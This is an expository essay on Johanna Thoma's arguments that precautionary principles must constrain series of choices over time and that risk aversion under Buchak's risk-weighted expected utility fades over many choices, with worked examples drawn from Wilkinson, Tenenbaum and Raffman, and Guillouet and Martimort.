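# Johanna Thoma's "Time for Caution": precautionary principles and risk across many choices

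## Precaution, risk aversion and choosing over time

"Time for Caution" is a 2022 paper by the philosopher Johanna Thoma about precautionary principles, which are rules that require protective action once a possible harm passes some threshold of likelihood and severity. Thoma argues that such a rule can work only if it constrains a whole series of choices, because risks large enough to trigger it usually build up over time. She then argues that these rules themselves encourage delay, partly because their thresholds are vague and partly because people ignore bygone risks, which are risks they already took in earlier choices. What follows relies on the paper's abstract for her argument.

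*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), an earlier paper by Thoma, is about risk aversion, the preference for a safer option over a riskier one with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. "Time for Caution" is not. In the earlier paper, she argues that a prominent rival to the standard theory of rational choice recommends nearly the same choices as the standard theory once a person considers a lifetime of risky choices together. Both papers are about risk across many choices, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

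### Precautionary principles

Most of the examples in this debate come from two official texts. The first is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in June 1992. Under this principle, states facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures.

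The second text, the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is stronger. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from North America and Europe wrote it at a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. They complained that existing regulation, especially when based on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and nature. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. They also moved the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. Some critics have read this as requiring proof of absolute safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that is a misreading, because the proponent has to show safety up to some agreed standard, where previously an opponent had to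 show harm up to some standard.

The Wingspread text demands action, while the Rio text only rules out using a lack of full certainty as a reason not to act. That may rule out very little. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the Rio version close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective protection against a disaster. He contrasts it with a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people must either take precautions or drop an activity if its consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain. Aven's version has no clause about cost-effectiveness, so it can conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

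Philosophers have tried to turn these texts into principles a decision-maker could apply. Most of their versions combine a harm, a state of knowledge about the harm, and a response. Thoma discusses one such version, which calls for giving up an activity, reducing it, or taking precautions whenever its potential harmful effects surpass some threshold of likelihood and severity.

Without thresholds, a precautionary rule can give up a great deal for very little safety. One such rule is maximin, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is best. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on which of two scenarios comes about, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. Since the rule ignores probabilities, it would still favour that option if the scenario with the 15 had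 a probability of 0.99. A precautionary principle without a threshold has a similar problem. As Stefánsson points out, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could then outweigh any benefit.

But thresholds create their own problem. Stefánsson considers a principle that lets a planner ignore catastrophic risk below a certain level. He proves, under some technical assumptions, that the planner's overall ranking of policies can then fail to reflect how she ranks them area by area. She could not assess each product or region separately, and would have to assess together every policy she will ever consider, which nobody can do. This counts against treating precaution as a check to run on one proposal at a time.

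The case for precautionary principles is largely historical. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces what happened after the first warnings about fourteen well-known hazards. Reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898. The warning about chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came in 1974. In most of the case studies, misplaced certainty that there was no harm did much to delay prevention. Long latency made this worse for asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, because decades of further damage were already on the way before anyone could have had proof to act on. Financial incentives also favour delay, because the costs of prevention are visible and fall early on identifiable parties, while the costs of doing nothing tend to fall later and on no one in particular.

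Defenders conclude that uncertainty must no longer be a reason to wait. The history does support them, but less than it may seem to. These hazards all turned out to be genuine, so they don't show how often early warnings are wrong. The agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, also wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. A rule about how much evidence to demand does not obviously help when political will is lacking. This matters for Thoma, who challenges the hope that a precautionary principle will guard people against procrastination.

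### Expected value and two kinds of risk aversion

Understanding the 2019 paper requires some decision theory. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet on a fair coin that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−100) = +$50. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered this bet to a colleague, who turned it down but would have accepted a series of one hundred such bets.

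The standard way to make sense of the refusal is to say that dollars are the wrong thing to average. Expected utility theory replaces each sum of money with its utility, a number for how much the person values having it:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the utility function. If u is concave, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than a gain of the same size raises it. Thoma gives the example of someone with $100 whose utility is the square root of her wealth. If she refuses the bet, her utility is √100 = 10. If she accepts, her expected utility is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66, so she refuses.

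This works for one bet, but it has odd consequences for other choices. Suppose a person would refuse the same bet at every relevant level of wealth, and concavity alone explains why. Thoma works out that a dollar $2,000 above her present wealth is then worth at most 0.2% as much to her as a dollar $100 below it. Hardly anyone values money like that. She would also have to turn down large gambles that almost everyone would consider excellent.

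Lara Buchak illustrates a more basic complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first but hates to risk a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Their reasons are different, but expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

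Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), keeps the two reasons apart. It adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities, a risk function r. First arrange the outcomes of a gamble g from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Then:

REU(g) = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or a better outcome, and the other Ps are defined in the same way. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds the improvement from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely she is to get at least that better outcome.

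The risk function r turns probabilities into those weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak also requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing, because she thinks an improvement in any possible outcome should always count in a gamble's favour to some extent. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability. With r(p) = p², for instance, a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a probability of 0.1 gets only 0.01.

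Now apply this to Samuelson's bet. Let r(p) = p², and let utility simply equal dollars won or lost, so that concavity plays no part. The worst outcome is −100. The step up from there to +200 is worth 300, and its probability is 0.5, which gives it a weight of 0.25:

REU = −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25

Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses, even though the expected value is +$50. She would accept only if the prize exceeded $300. Easwaran recommends attaching weights directly to the outcomes, and weights of 0.25 for the win and 0.75 for the loss give the same answer. She still believes the coin is fair, but she gives the loss three times as much weight as the win.

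Buchak thinks this can be rational. On her view, two people may share all their beliefs and goals and still differ in how they pursue those goals under risk, one more cautiously than the other. The risk function represents each person's attitude to risk. John Quiggin had already published the formula in 1982 as a description of how people in fact choose, and Buchak's contribution was to defend it as an account of how they may rationally choose.

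REU differs in kind from a precautionary principle, even when the person using it is very cautious. A precautionary principle calls for a response only once a threat is likely enough and bad enough. REU has no such trigger, because every possible outcome, good or bad, makes some difference to the total. A large enough prize can also make up for a given loss at any fixed probability.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

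According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed worry about theories like Buchak's is that they leave people inconsistent over time, because someone may prefer a plan at first and then prefer to abandon it halfway. To say what such a person should do, we need a rule for making a series of choices as well as a way of valuing gambles.

The classic example, which Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson use in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is Ulysses sailing past the sirens. He first decides whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If he stays free, he must decide when he hears the singing whether to sail on or stay on the island for good. He would most like to listen unbound and then go home, but he can predict that he will want to stay once he hears the sirens.

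A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out, even if he later prefers something else. A resolute Ulysses listens to the Sirens without being tied up, then sails home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will prefer later and takes that into account when he chooses now. A sophisticated Ulysses expects to give in to the Sirens, so he rules out sailing home untied and asks to be tied up.

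Ulysses has a temptation to deal with. With REU the same kind of conflict can arise in someone whose tastes never change. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² hears on Monday that she may take a coin bet that day and an identical one on Tuesday. Each wins $250 or loses $100, and she will learn both results on Wednesday. A single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 350 = −12.5 to her, so on its own she would refuse it. Taking both gives her a 1/4 chance of losing $200, a 1/2 chance of winning $150 and a 1/4 chance of winning $500:

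REU = −200 + 0.75² × 350 + 0.25² × 350 = +18.75

So she would like to take both bets together, although she dislikes each one by itself. If she is resolute, she accepts on Monday and again on Tuesday. If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the end. Thoma describes the sophisticated agent as treating each choice as though it were the first in a series. Judged that way, Tuesday's bet is worth −12.5, so she will refuse it. That leaves Monday's bet on its own, also worth −12.5, and she refuses it too, even though she preferred at the outset to take both.

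Her refusal on Tuesday depends on ignoring Monday's bet. If she accepted that bet, its result is still unknown, so she could instead compare holding both bets, worth 18.75, with holding only Monday's, worth −12.5, and she would then accept Tuesday's. If she already knew Monday's result, only Tuesday's bet would be undecided, and she would value it at −12.5 whether she had won or lost on Monday.

Sophistication can also cost her money. On Monday she would pay up to $18.75 to be bound to both bets, even though she could take both and pay nothing. Some philosophers, including R.A. Briggs, treat this kind of avoidable loss as a sign of irrationality, but Buchak disagrees. Resolute choice avoids the payment but requires her to do something on Tuesday that she would by then rather not do. Isaac Levi, Patrick Maher and Steele have doubted that rationality can require, or even permit, a person to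 act against her present preferences.

Thoma assumes resolute choice for most of her 2019 argument. Her reasons are partly strategic, since several defenders of rivals to expected utility theory rely on it themselves. But she also thinks resolute choice is defensible. If a person's goals consist only in how she values outcomes, as Buchak holds, then she can carry out a plan against a passing preference between gambles without acting against any of her goals. Thoma adds that people often manage something like this in ordinary life, as when investors who could sell at any time hold on for the long-term return.

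## Why Thoma says precaution must apply over time

Thoma's argument depends on the premise that serious risks usually build up over many choices, each adding very little. If people apply a precautionary principle to each choice separately, it may never require anything of them, and the harm can still build up.

Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to be diachronic, meaning that it constrains a series of choices over time, and that such a principle needs more structure than the usual formulations have. Her worry about vague thresholds and bygone risks applies even to principles with that structure. There seems to be no published reply to the paper, so the objections below do not come from published critics.

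Thoma's premise is about typical cases and has exceptions. Some single choices, such as releasing an organism that nobody could recall, carry enough risk on their own to call for precaution, and a principle applied to one choice at a time can deal with those. But greenhouse gases and chlorofluorocarbons, two of the standard examples in this debate, fit her description.

### How small risks slip past a threshold

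The following example is an illustration and does not come from Thoma. Suppose each act of some kind has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. A precautionary principle calls for action once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. The chance that at least one of n acts causes a disaster is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Ten acts carry a total risk of just under 1%, and eleven carry about 1.09%. A hundred carry about 9.5%, and a thousand about 63%.

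Someone who judges each act alone sees a 0.1% risk of harm each time and can go on forever. Looking further ahead may not stop her either. Suppose she considers performing a thousand acts, sees the 63% risk, and cuts her plan to ten. After ten safe acts she makes a new plan. She leaves out the earlier acts because they did no harm, so ten more acts again carry a risk of just under 1%. If she does this a hundred times and no act causes harm, she will have performed a thousand acts without ever making a plan that broke the rule.

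Here, a person plans to stop after ten acts but carries on. The coin bets on Monday and Tuesday similarly led a person to abandon their original plan, since someone who wanted both bets at the outset would stop after the first.

### What the principle has to specify

The usual formulations of the precautionary principle don't specify a time period. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a general form from Alan Randall, in which strong enough evidence that "an activity" raises a serious enough threat calls for a strong enough remedy. "An activity" could mean one act or many acts over a century. Daniel Steel's version is closer to what Thoma wants. It requires decision-makers to choose a safety target first, treat failure to meet it as the harm, and not let uncertainty lead to continual delay. If the safety target covered a stated period, Steel's principle would be diachronic.

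More formal versions compare options two at a time. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines one that rules out an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. A decision theorist could reply to Thoma that nothing is missing, because an option may be a whole plan. But the person in the example had an acceptable plan at every stage. She lacked a reason to keep to it, and a ranking of plans does not give her one unless she is also a resolute chooser.

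A diachronic principle must also specify which acts to count together. Suppose a company performs six risky acts of one kind and six of another, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. Each group carries a risk of about 0.6%, but all twelve acts together carry about 1.19%, which is over the threshold. This favours a broad count, but the broader the count, the closer it comes to the impossible task Stefánsson described of assessing every policy at once.

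The choice of period is just as difficult. A limit of ten acts a year allows a thousand acts in a century, which together carry a 63% risk. A limit of ten acts for all time would forbid the eleventh even if it brought an enormous benefit. Over an unlimited future, any constant risk, however small, eventually accumulates past any fixed limit below 100%. To stay under 1% forever, a society would have to keep lowering the risk it runs, for example by allowing 0.5% in the first century, 0.25% in the second, and half the previous century's risk in each century after that.

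The principle must also specify whose acts count. If a hundred firms perform ten acts each, every firm stays within the limit, but together they create a 63% risk. The potential victims have no reason to care which firm causes the disaster. Yet if the principle applies to all the firms' acts combined, a firm can breach it with its first act because of what other firms did. Somebody has to divide the permitted risk among the firms, and no threshold of likelihood and severity can determine how to do that fairly.

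### Vague thresholds and the self-torturer

The example used a threshold of exactly 1%, but real principles use terms like "serious threats" or "unacceptable risks". Nobody would say that a risk of 0.996% is acceptable and one of 1.09% is not. So a person who accepts the principle and fully intends to follow it can still reason that one more act will not turn an acceptable risk into a serious one, and that she can start taking precautions afterwards. But she can reason the same way before every later act.

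A well-known puzzle has a similar form. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Quinn imagined a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the current up one setting, and she can never turn it back down. She cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each turn looks like an excellent deal. But the high settings are agony, and once there she would give back all the money to return to zero.

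The parallel with risk is imperfect because the self-torturer cannot feel a single step, whereas anyone can calculate that each act in the example adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. But knowing the size of each step would not tell her where to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the puzzle remains even if she can just feel each step, because $100,000 still seems worth a slight increase in pain.

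Luke Elson writes in *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026) that many philosophers, including Quinn, think the self-torturer should consider the whole sequence, pick a reasonable stopping point and stop there. Elson would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm, and thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He sees the same problem in climate policy. A small rise in British aviation taxes could put people out of work while making a negligible difference to the climate, so each such measure seems not worth taking when considered alone.

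Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a case close to the worked example. Suppose each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer, and each gives the same pleasure however many came before. Every choice about whether to smoke is then identical. They argue that orthodox decision theory requires someone with stable preferences either to always smoke or to never smoke. They find this implausible, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health seems rational.

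A precautionary principle that permits ten acts and forbids the eleventh also treats identical choices differently. If the orthodox view is correct, a limit on total risk is the wrong kind of rule for such cases, and its tendency to encourage delay is a minor problem. Tenenbaum and Raffman think people can have attitudes to a whole series as well as to each choice in it. On their view, the self-torturer may accept any one offer if it comes alone, but must stop somewhere if the offers come in a series. This would make a limit on total risk coherent, but it would leave the exact stopping point open, so people could still delay.

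### Why count a risk that did no harm?

Thoma's point about bygone risks raises its own difficulty. After ten acts known to have been safe, the eleventh carries a 0.1% risk, as the first did. The principle allows a newcomer to perform the act but forbids it to someone who has already done it safely ten times, although the danger to everyone else is the same. This looks like the mistake of continuing or abandoning a project because of money already spent.

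Tenenbaum and Raffman offer some support for taking past choices into account. They imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each earlier turn of the dial and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational each time he accepts, even though he ends up in agony, while an ordinary self-torturer who reaches the same setting seems irrational. So knowing one's past choices appears to matter. But the amnesiac also doesn't know that more offers are coming, and that alone might explain the difference.

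A better reason for counting safe acts is that it helps a person keep to the limit she planned. If it is right to leave out the first ten acts now, it will be right to leave out the first twenty later, and she ends up with no limit. On this view, the past matters only because the plan does, so the reason may not persuade someone who never made the plan, such as a newly elected government.

She could also ignore her past acts and require that her next thousand acts together carry a risk of less than 1%. That allows about 0.001% each, a hundred times stricter than before. But if the thousand-act window moves forward as she acts, the risk still builds up, only more slowly, and again reaches about 63% after 100,000 acts. That may be good enough for a person planning for one lifetime, but less so for a society that hopes to last.

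Many risks from past choices are still pending, and it is much easier to argue that these should count in later decisions. *Zeno at the Steering Wheel* (2009) contrasts exposure to harmful chemicals or radiation, which can leave lasting damage in the body, with the risk of a car crash, where nothing accumulates. Past greenhouse gas emissions resemble the chemicals because they are still in the atmosphere and still adding to the danger. Even a purely forward-looking person should take them into account, just as the person with the coin bets should consider Monday's bet on Tuesday if its result is still unknown. Someone who ignores them is mistaken about the present, and better records could correct the mistake. Thoma's worry is harder to resolve for risks that are over, because it is debatable whether ignoring those is a mistake.

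Pending risks create another problem for a rule that only forbids crossing the threshold. If past emissions have already put the world over it, no further emission can cross it, so the rule would do nothing just when the danger was greatest. The version Thoma discusses avoids this because it also calls for reducing an activity or taking precautions, but it would still have to specify how far the risk must fall.

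Past risks can also matter as evidence. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, model a decision-maker whose actions add to a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe becomes more likely, but nobody can observe the crossing. Two histories can produce the same stock but justify different beliefs. If most of the stock built up long ago and no catastrophe followed, there is reason to think that the tipping point still lies ahead. If the stock has risen sharply only recently, survival so far is almost no evidence about whether the tipping point has been passed.

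This evidence can be weak even after a long time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world has already passed a tipping point, and that passing it brings a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the 50% only to about 47.5%, and a hundred years would lower it to about 27%. So a safe record is a reason to revise the estimated risk, but usually a poor reason to restart the count from zero.

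### Forbidding every risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also start from the fact that small risks accumulate, but they use it to defend precaution. They are concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. Someone may accept a tiny chance of ruin as a one-off, survive, and then accept another for the same reason. If she keeps doing this, ruin becomes practically certain. With a risk of one in ten thousand each time, the cumulative chance of ruin passes 99% after about 46,000 exposures.

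They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were inevitable, and refuse it whatever the benefits. They apply this rule only to harms that could spread through a whole system, and leave localised harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore favour severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but consider the potential harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

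Unlike the version Thoma discusses, this principle doesn't require a harm to be likely enough, which makes it a real alternative to a diachronic principle. It applies to one choice at a time and would forbid the first act in the worked example if the disaster were ruinous. There would be no need to track how the risk adds up towards a threshold.

Repeated exposure, however, leads to near-certain ruin only if it continues long enough and the risk doesn't shrink. A person who stops after ten acts at 0.1% each runs a risk of just under 1%, and it is hard to see why she should treat ruin as inevitable. Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite gain. On that view, a 0.1% chance of ruin is as bad as a 50% chance, and the principle gives no way to choose when every option carries some risk.

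They try to avoid paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for three billion years. This brings back a line between genuine and negligible risks. If that line is vague, people can again argue that their next act carries only a negligible risk.

### Budgets, legal limits and binding institutions

A sharp legal limit seems to solve the problem of vagueness. If the law allows ten acts, the eleventh is a violation, and nobody has to judge whether the risk has become serious. Elson similarly argues that we should stick to agreed climate targets even though slightly higher or lower ones would have been just as reasonable.

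But because the number is arbitrary, people can also argue for changing it. If ten was never special, a legislature can raise the limit to eleven this year and twelve the next. A sharp limit also depends on an agreed estimate of the risk. If some experts estimate it at 0.05% per act and others at 0.2%, the same 1% limit allows either twenty acts or five.

Another advantage of a fixed budget for total risk is that past acts continue to count against it. But a government can still delay the difficult changes by using up the whole budget early and leaving them all to its successors.

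A binding institution might do better. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, define the precautionary principle as a cap on actions that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. One of their examples is Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban growing genetically modified crops for four years.

In their model, the value of a cap depends on what decision-makers can observe. If they know where the tipping point is, or find out as soon as they pass it, they have no reason to depart from their original plan, and a cap only makes things worse. If they cannot tell whether they have passed it, they want to commit to restraint but are later tempted to do more than they planned. An early cap then helps if they are unlikely to reach the tipping point soon, because in that case they would otherwise do too much at the start.

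In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) replace the single decision-maker with a succession of officials. Each official can see the current stock, but takes office with the same fixed belief about the tipping point and ignores the evidence from survival so far. If this belief is too pessimistic, officials choose too much activity early on, because they think they have probably passed the tipping point and so see less left to protect. An early cap on activity can correct this. If the belief is too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may be the better rule.

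These results support Thoma's concern about each decision-maker starting afresh, but the officials in the model ignore the fact that they survived earlier risks, while the people she describes ignore the risks themselves. The cap is also temporary, and it is meant to raise expected welfare rather than keep the total risk below a threshold. In the worked example, it might slow down the first few acts and then let the total risk climb past 1%. In the 2026 model, Guillouet and Martimort establish the benefit only for a cap that lasts a very short time, so the result does not show how long a real one should last.

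They suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or laws that require officials to learn from experience, would reduce the need for blunt caps. Such an agency could also help with Thoma's problem by keeping a running total across changes of government. It would still need instructions about which acts to include, and a later government could raise its limit or abolish it.

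## Does risk aversion disappear over many choices?

Small risks of disaster add up, but a person's chance of losing overall falls as she takes a larger number of favourable bets. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma uses this fact to argue against the claim that Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) can justify the caution people show in everyday choices.

### Samuelson's colleague

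Samuelson's colleague refused a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100, but would have taken a hundred of them. Both answers look sensible. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money only if he won 33 flips or fewer, a probability of about 0.04%.

Expected utility theory has trouble accounting for this pair of answers. Samuelson proved that if a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he must refuse the series too. Stephen Ross later showed that the two answers can be consistent if that assumption fails, but Thoma thinks they are reasonable even if it holds. She also cites Matthew Rabin's calculation that if concave utility explains why the colleague refuses the single bet, the colleague should also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

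REU seems to do better. With r(p) = p² and every dollar valued equally, one bet is worth −$25 to the colleague, two together are worth −$12.50, and three about $9.38, so he would refuse one or two bets and accept three or more. A hundred are worth about $4,155. Thoma's manuscript gives $4,004.56, which appears to be a slip, but her argument depends only on the value being large and positive.

These figures are easy to check. With r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the expected value of the lower of two independent draws, because the chance that both draws reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. For the hundred bets, the lower of two totals falls short of the expected $5,000 by about $845 on average. With four hundred bets, the expected gain quadruples to $20,000, but the shortfall only doubles. Buchak proved in general that the REU of a repeated gamble, divided by the number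 of repetitions, approaches the gamble's expected utility.

### A life as one long series

Thoma uses this result to argue against REU. Most people will never be offered a hundred coin flips at once, but they face something similar over the years. One of her examples is choosing every day between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that may arrive early or late. Another is choosing between a lunch restaurant that is reliably bland and one that is either great or unpleasant. Her third example is investing, and she suggests the colleague was probably already taking worse bets than Samuelson's every day by keeping retirement savings in shares.

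Decision theorists distinguish a small-world problem, which leaves out some relevant matters, from the grand-world problem, which includes everything that could affect the decision. Thoma follows James Joyce in holding that a small-world decision is rational only if the person has good reason to think she would decide the same way in the grand world. When a person makes choices over time, the grand-world problem for any one of them includes every choice she may face in her life.

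An expected utility maximiser can usually evaluate each gamble separately. If her gambles are independent and winning one doesn't change how much she values winning another, the value of the series is the sum of the values of its parts. A risk-weighted expected utility (REU) maximiser has to consider her gambles together, because under REU each one affects what the others are worth. If she is resolute, she will follow the best plan for her whole life, which means accepting nearly every small bet with a positive expected value. She will then behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser, and her risk function will make a noticeable difference only in imaginary choices that she faces once and in isolation.

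Thoma relies on Buchak's theorem for repetitions of one gamble, and says she is speculating when she extends the conclusion to a mixture of different gambles. She also thinks the difficulty affects other theories besides Buchak's. Any theory that endorses both of the colleague's answers must value a series of gambles differently from the individual gambles in it, so it will face the same question about framing.

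A related dispute concerns the Allais preferences, which Buchak's theory is supposed to explain. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory does not allow both preferences. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each fixed prize with a spread of possible outcomes and found that Buchak's theory no longer produced the Allais preferences. Buchak defended the theory with two replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) disputes both replies and points out that even someone who takes the certain million still has other plans that may go well or badly.

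### The cost of a narrower frame

A defender of REU could reply that people may consider their choices one or a few at a time. This preserves risk aversion, but Thoma argues that the theory then gives hardly any guidance. Suppose the commuting and lunch choices have the same stakes and odds as Samuelson's bet. Someone with r(p) = p² will cycle if she plans two commutes at a time, but take the train if she plans three. If she plans two commutes and one lunch together, she will take the train both days and eat at the riskier restaurant, although lunch has no effect on her journey.

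The risk function also stops describing a character trait, though Buchak meant it to show where a person falls between prudence and venturesomeness. A very cautious person who considers her whole life may accept a bet that a bolder person refuses because he considers the bet in isolation. Dropping resolute choice causes the same problem, because a person could then accept all, some or none of the bets with the same risk function and frame.

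A defender might add a rule for choosing frames, such as grouping all the choices that draw on one year's budget. Thoma accepts that people who always framed their choices the same way would behave consistently again. But the rule would then determine much of what Buchak meant the risk function to determine, and the defender would have to explain why a rational person should group choices by the year rather than by the month or the decade.

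### How many choices are enough?

Everything so far assumes that a lifetime contains enough choices for risk aversion to fade. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), asks how many choices that takes. The main example is a donor with $50 to spend on trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness. One charity will certainly cure one person. The other lobbies governments to improve sanitation and has a 1% chance of bringing about 101 cures, which gives an expected 1.01 cures.

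Wilkinson's first two theorems support Thoma. If one option has a strictly higher expected value than another, a risk-averse person will prefer enough repetitions of it to the same number of repetitions of the other. This holds for REU with any continuous risk function, and for expected utility with many concave utility functions. Two further theorems address her speculation about mixed gambles. They show that a risk-averse person will choose the option with the higher expected value even in a one-time choice, if enough other risky choices follow it.

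But the number of repetitions needed can be very large. Wilkinson's manuscript gives it as 11 for the trachoma choice when r(p) = p², but this appears to be a mistake. With 11 repetitions, the REU of the lobbying gamble is only about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 from the safe charity. With 10,000 repetitions it is about 9,533, still less than the safe charity's 10,000. The lobbying gamble becomes preferable at about 321,000 repetitions. A donor who made this choice every day would take about 880 years to reach that number and would spend about $16 million.

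Each choice adds 0.01 to the extra cures she can expect from always gambling. We can compare this total with the number of expected cures she would give up to eliminate the risk, which depends on her attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | Expected cures she would give up over n choices, for large n | Choices needed before she prefers gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u(v) = √v | about 25 in total | about 2,540 |
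| Expected utility, u(v) = ln(v + 1) | about 50 in total | about 5,060 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | about 5.7 × √n | about 321,000 |
| REU, r(p) = p⁴ | about 10.3 × √n | about 1.07 million |
| Expected utility, exponential | a fixed amount per choice | never, if she refuses a single gamble |

The two finite expected utility figures come from Wilkinson and are correct. The manuscript gives 55 for r(p) = p⁴, which is again far too low.

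These corrections strengthen Wilkinson's case. Wilkinson concedes that a moderately risk-averse donor who will give many more times cannot justify choosing the safe charity, but argues that one with more extreme risk aversion still can. The corrected figures make this concession unnecessary, at least for REU and if the donor's own gifts are the only source of uncertainty. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p², which Buchak treats as reasonable, would favour the safe charity throughout any human life.

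The example does favour Wilkinson, because the gamble is barely better than the safe option. If the lobbying had a 1% chance of curing 200 people, about 110 repetitions would be enough. Samuelson's bet needs only three because its expected gain is large compared with its spread. So Thoma's argument works well for small, clearly favourable bets, but poorly for long shots only slightly better than a sure thing.

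### Which exceptions matter

Wilkinson lists several kinds of exception. The least damaging to Thoma involves options with equal expected value. A risk-averse person will always prefer one certain cure to a coin flip between two cures and none, however often she repeats the choice. But an expected value maximiser is indifferent between these options, so expected value maximisation also permits the risk-averse person's choice.

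Constant absolute risk aversion is a more serious exception. Absolute risk aversion measures how sharply a person's utility function curves at a given level of value. If it is constant, as with the exponential function in the table, earlier wins and losses don't affect whether she will take another bet, so repetition never changes her mind. The exception is wider than Wilkinson's theorem allows. The theorem covers every utility function whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or falls, but with u(v) = −e⁻ᵛ − e⁻²ᵛ, absolute risk aversion falls as v grows without ever dropping below 1, and the donor still chooses the safe charity however many times she faces the choice.

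Also, for any pair of options on which REU and expected value can disagree, and any finite number of repetitions, someone could be risk-averse enough to still prefer the safer option. This shows that the theories differ, but not that any reasonable person is that risk-averse.

Another exception depends on rejecting resolute choice. Thoma had already noted that sophisticated choosers may accept favourable bets if they never know which will be the last. Wilkinson shows that they will often accept them even if they know when the series ends, as long as the safer options they expect to choose later also carry some risk. Near the end, however, few later gambles remain, so the sophisticated chooser becomes more cautious with age. Wilkinson compares this to the usual advice to hold safer investments as retirement approaches, and suggests that it could affect how an elderly philanthropist divides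 an estate.

### Rare choices with high stakes

The central disagreement is about choices that are rare and important. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. The stakes of such a choice can be high enough for even a moderately risk-averse person to prefer the safer option, however many small gambles they also face.

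The trachoma donor shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose she chooses between the charities once, and then faces 10,000 coin flips that each produce either two cures or none. With r(p) = p², the lobbying gamble adds 0.01 to her expected number of cures but about 0.27 to the number of cures she would give up to avoid the risk, so she still picks the safe charity. She would need to face about 8 million flips before she picked the lobbying charity. If both charities' results were a thousand times larger, she would need about 8 trillion.

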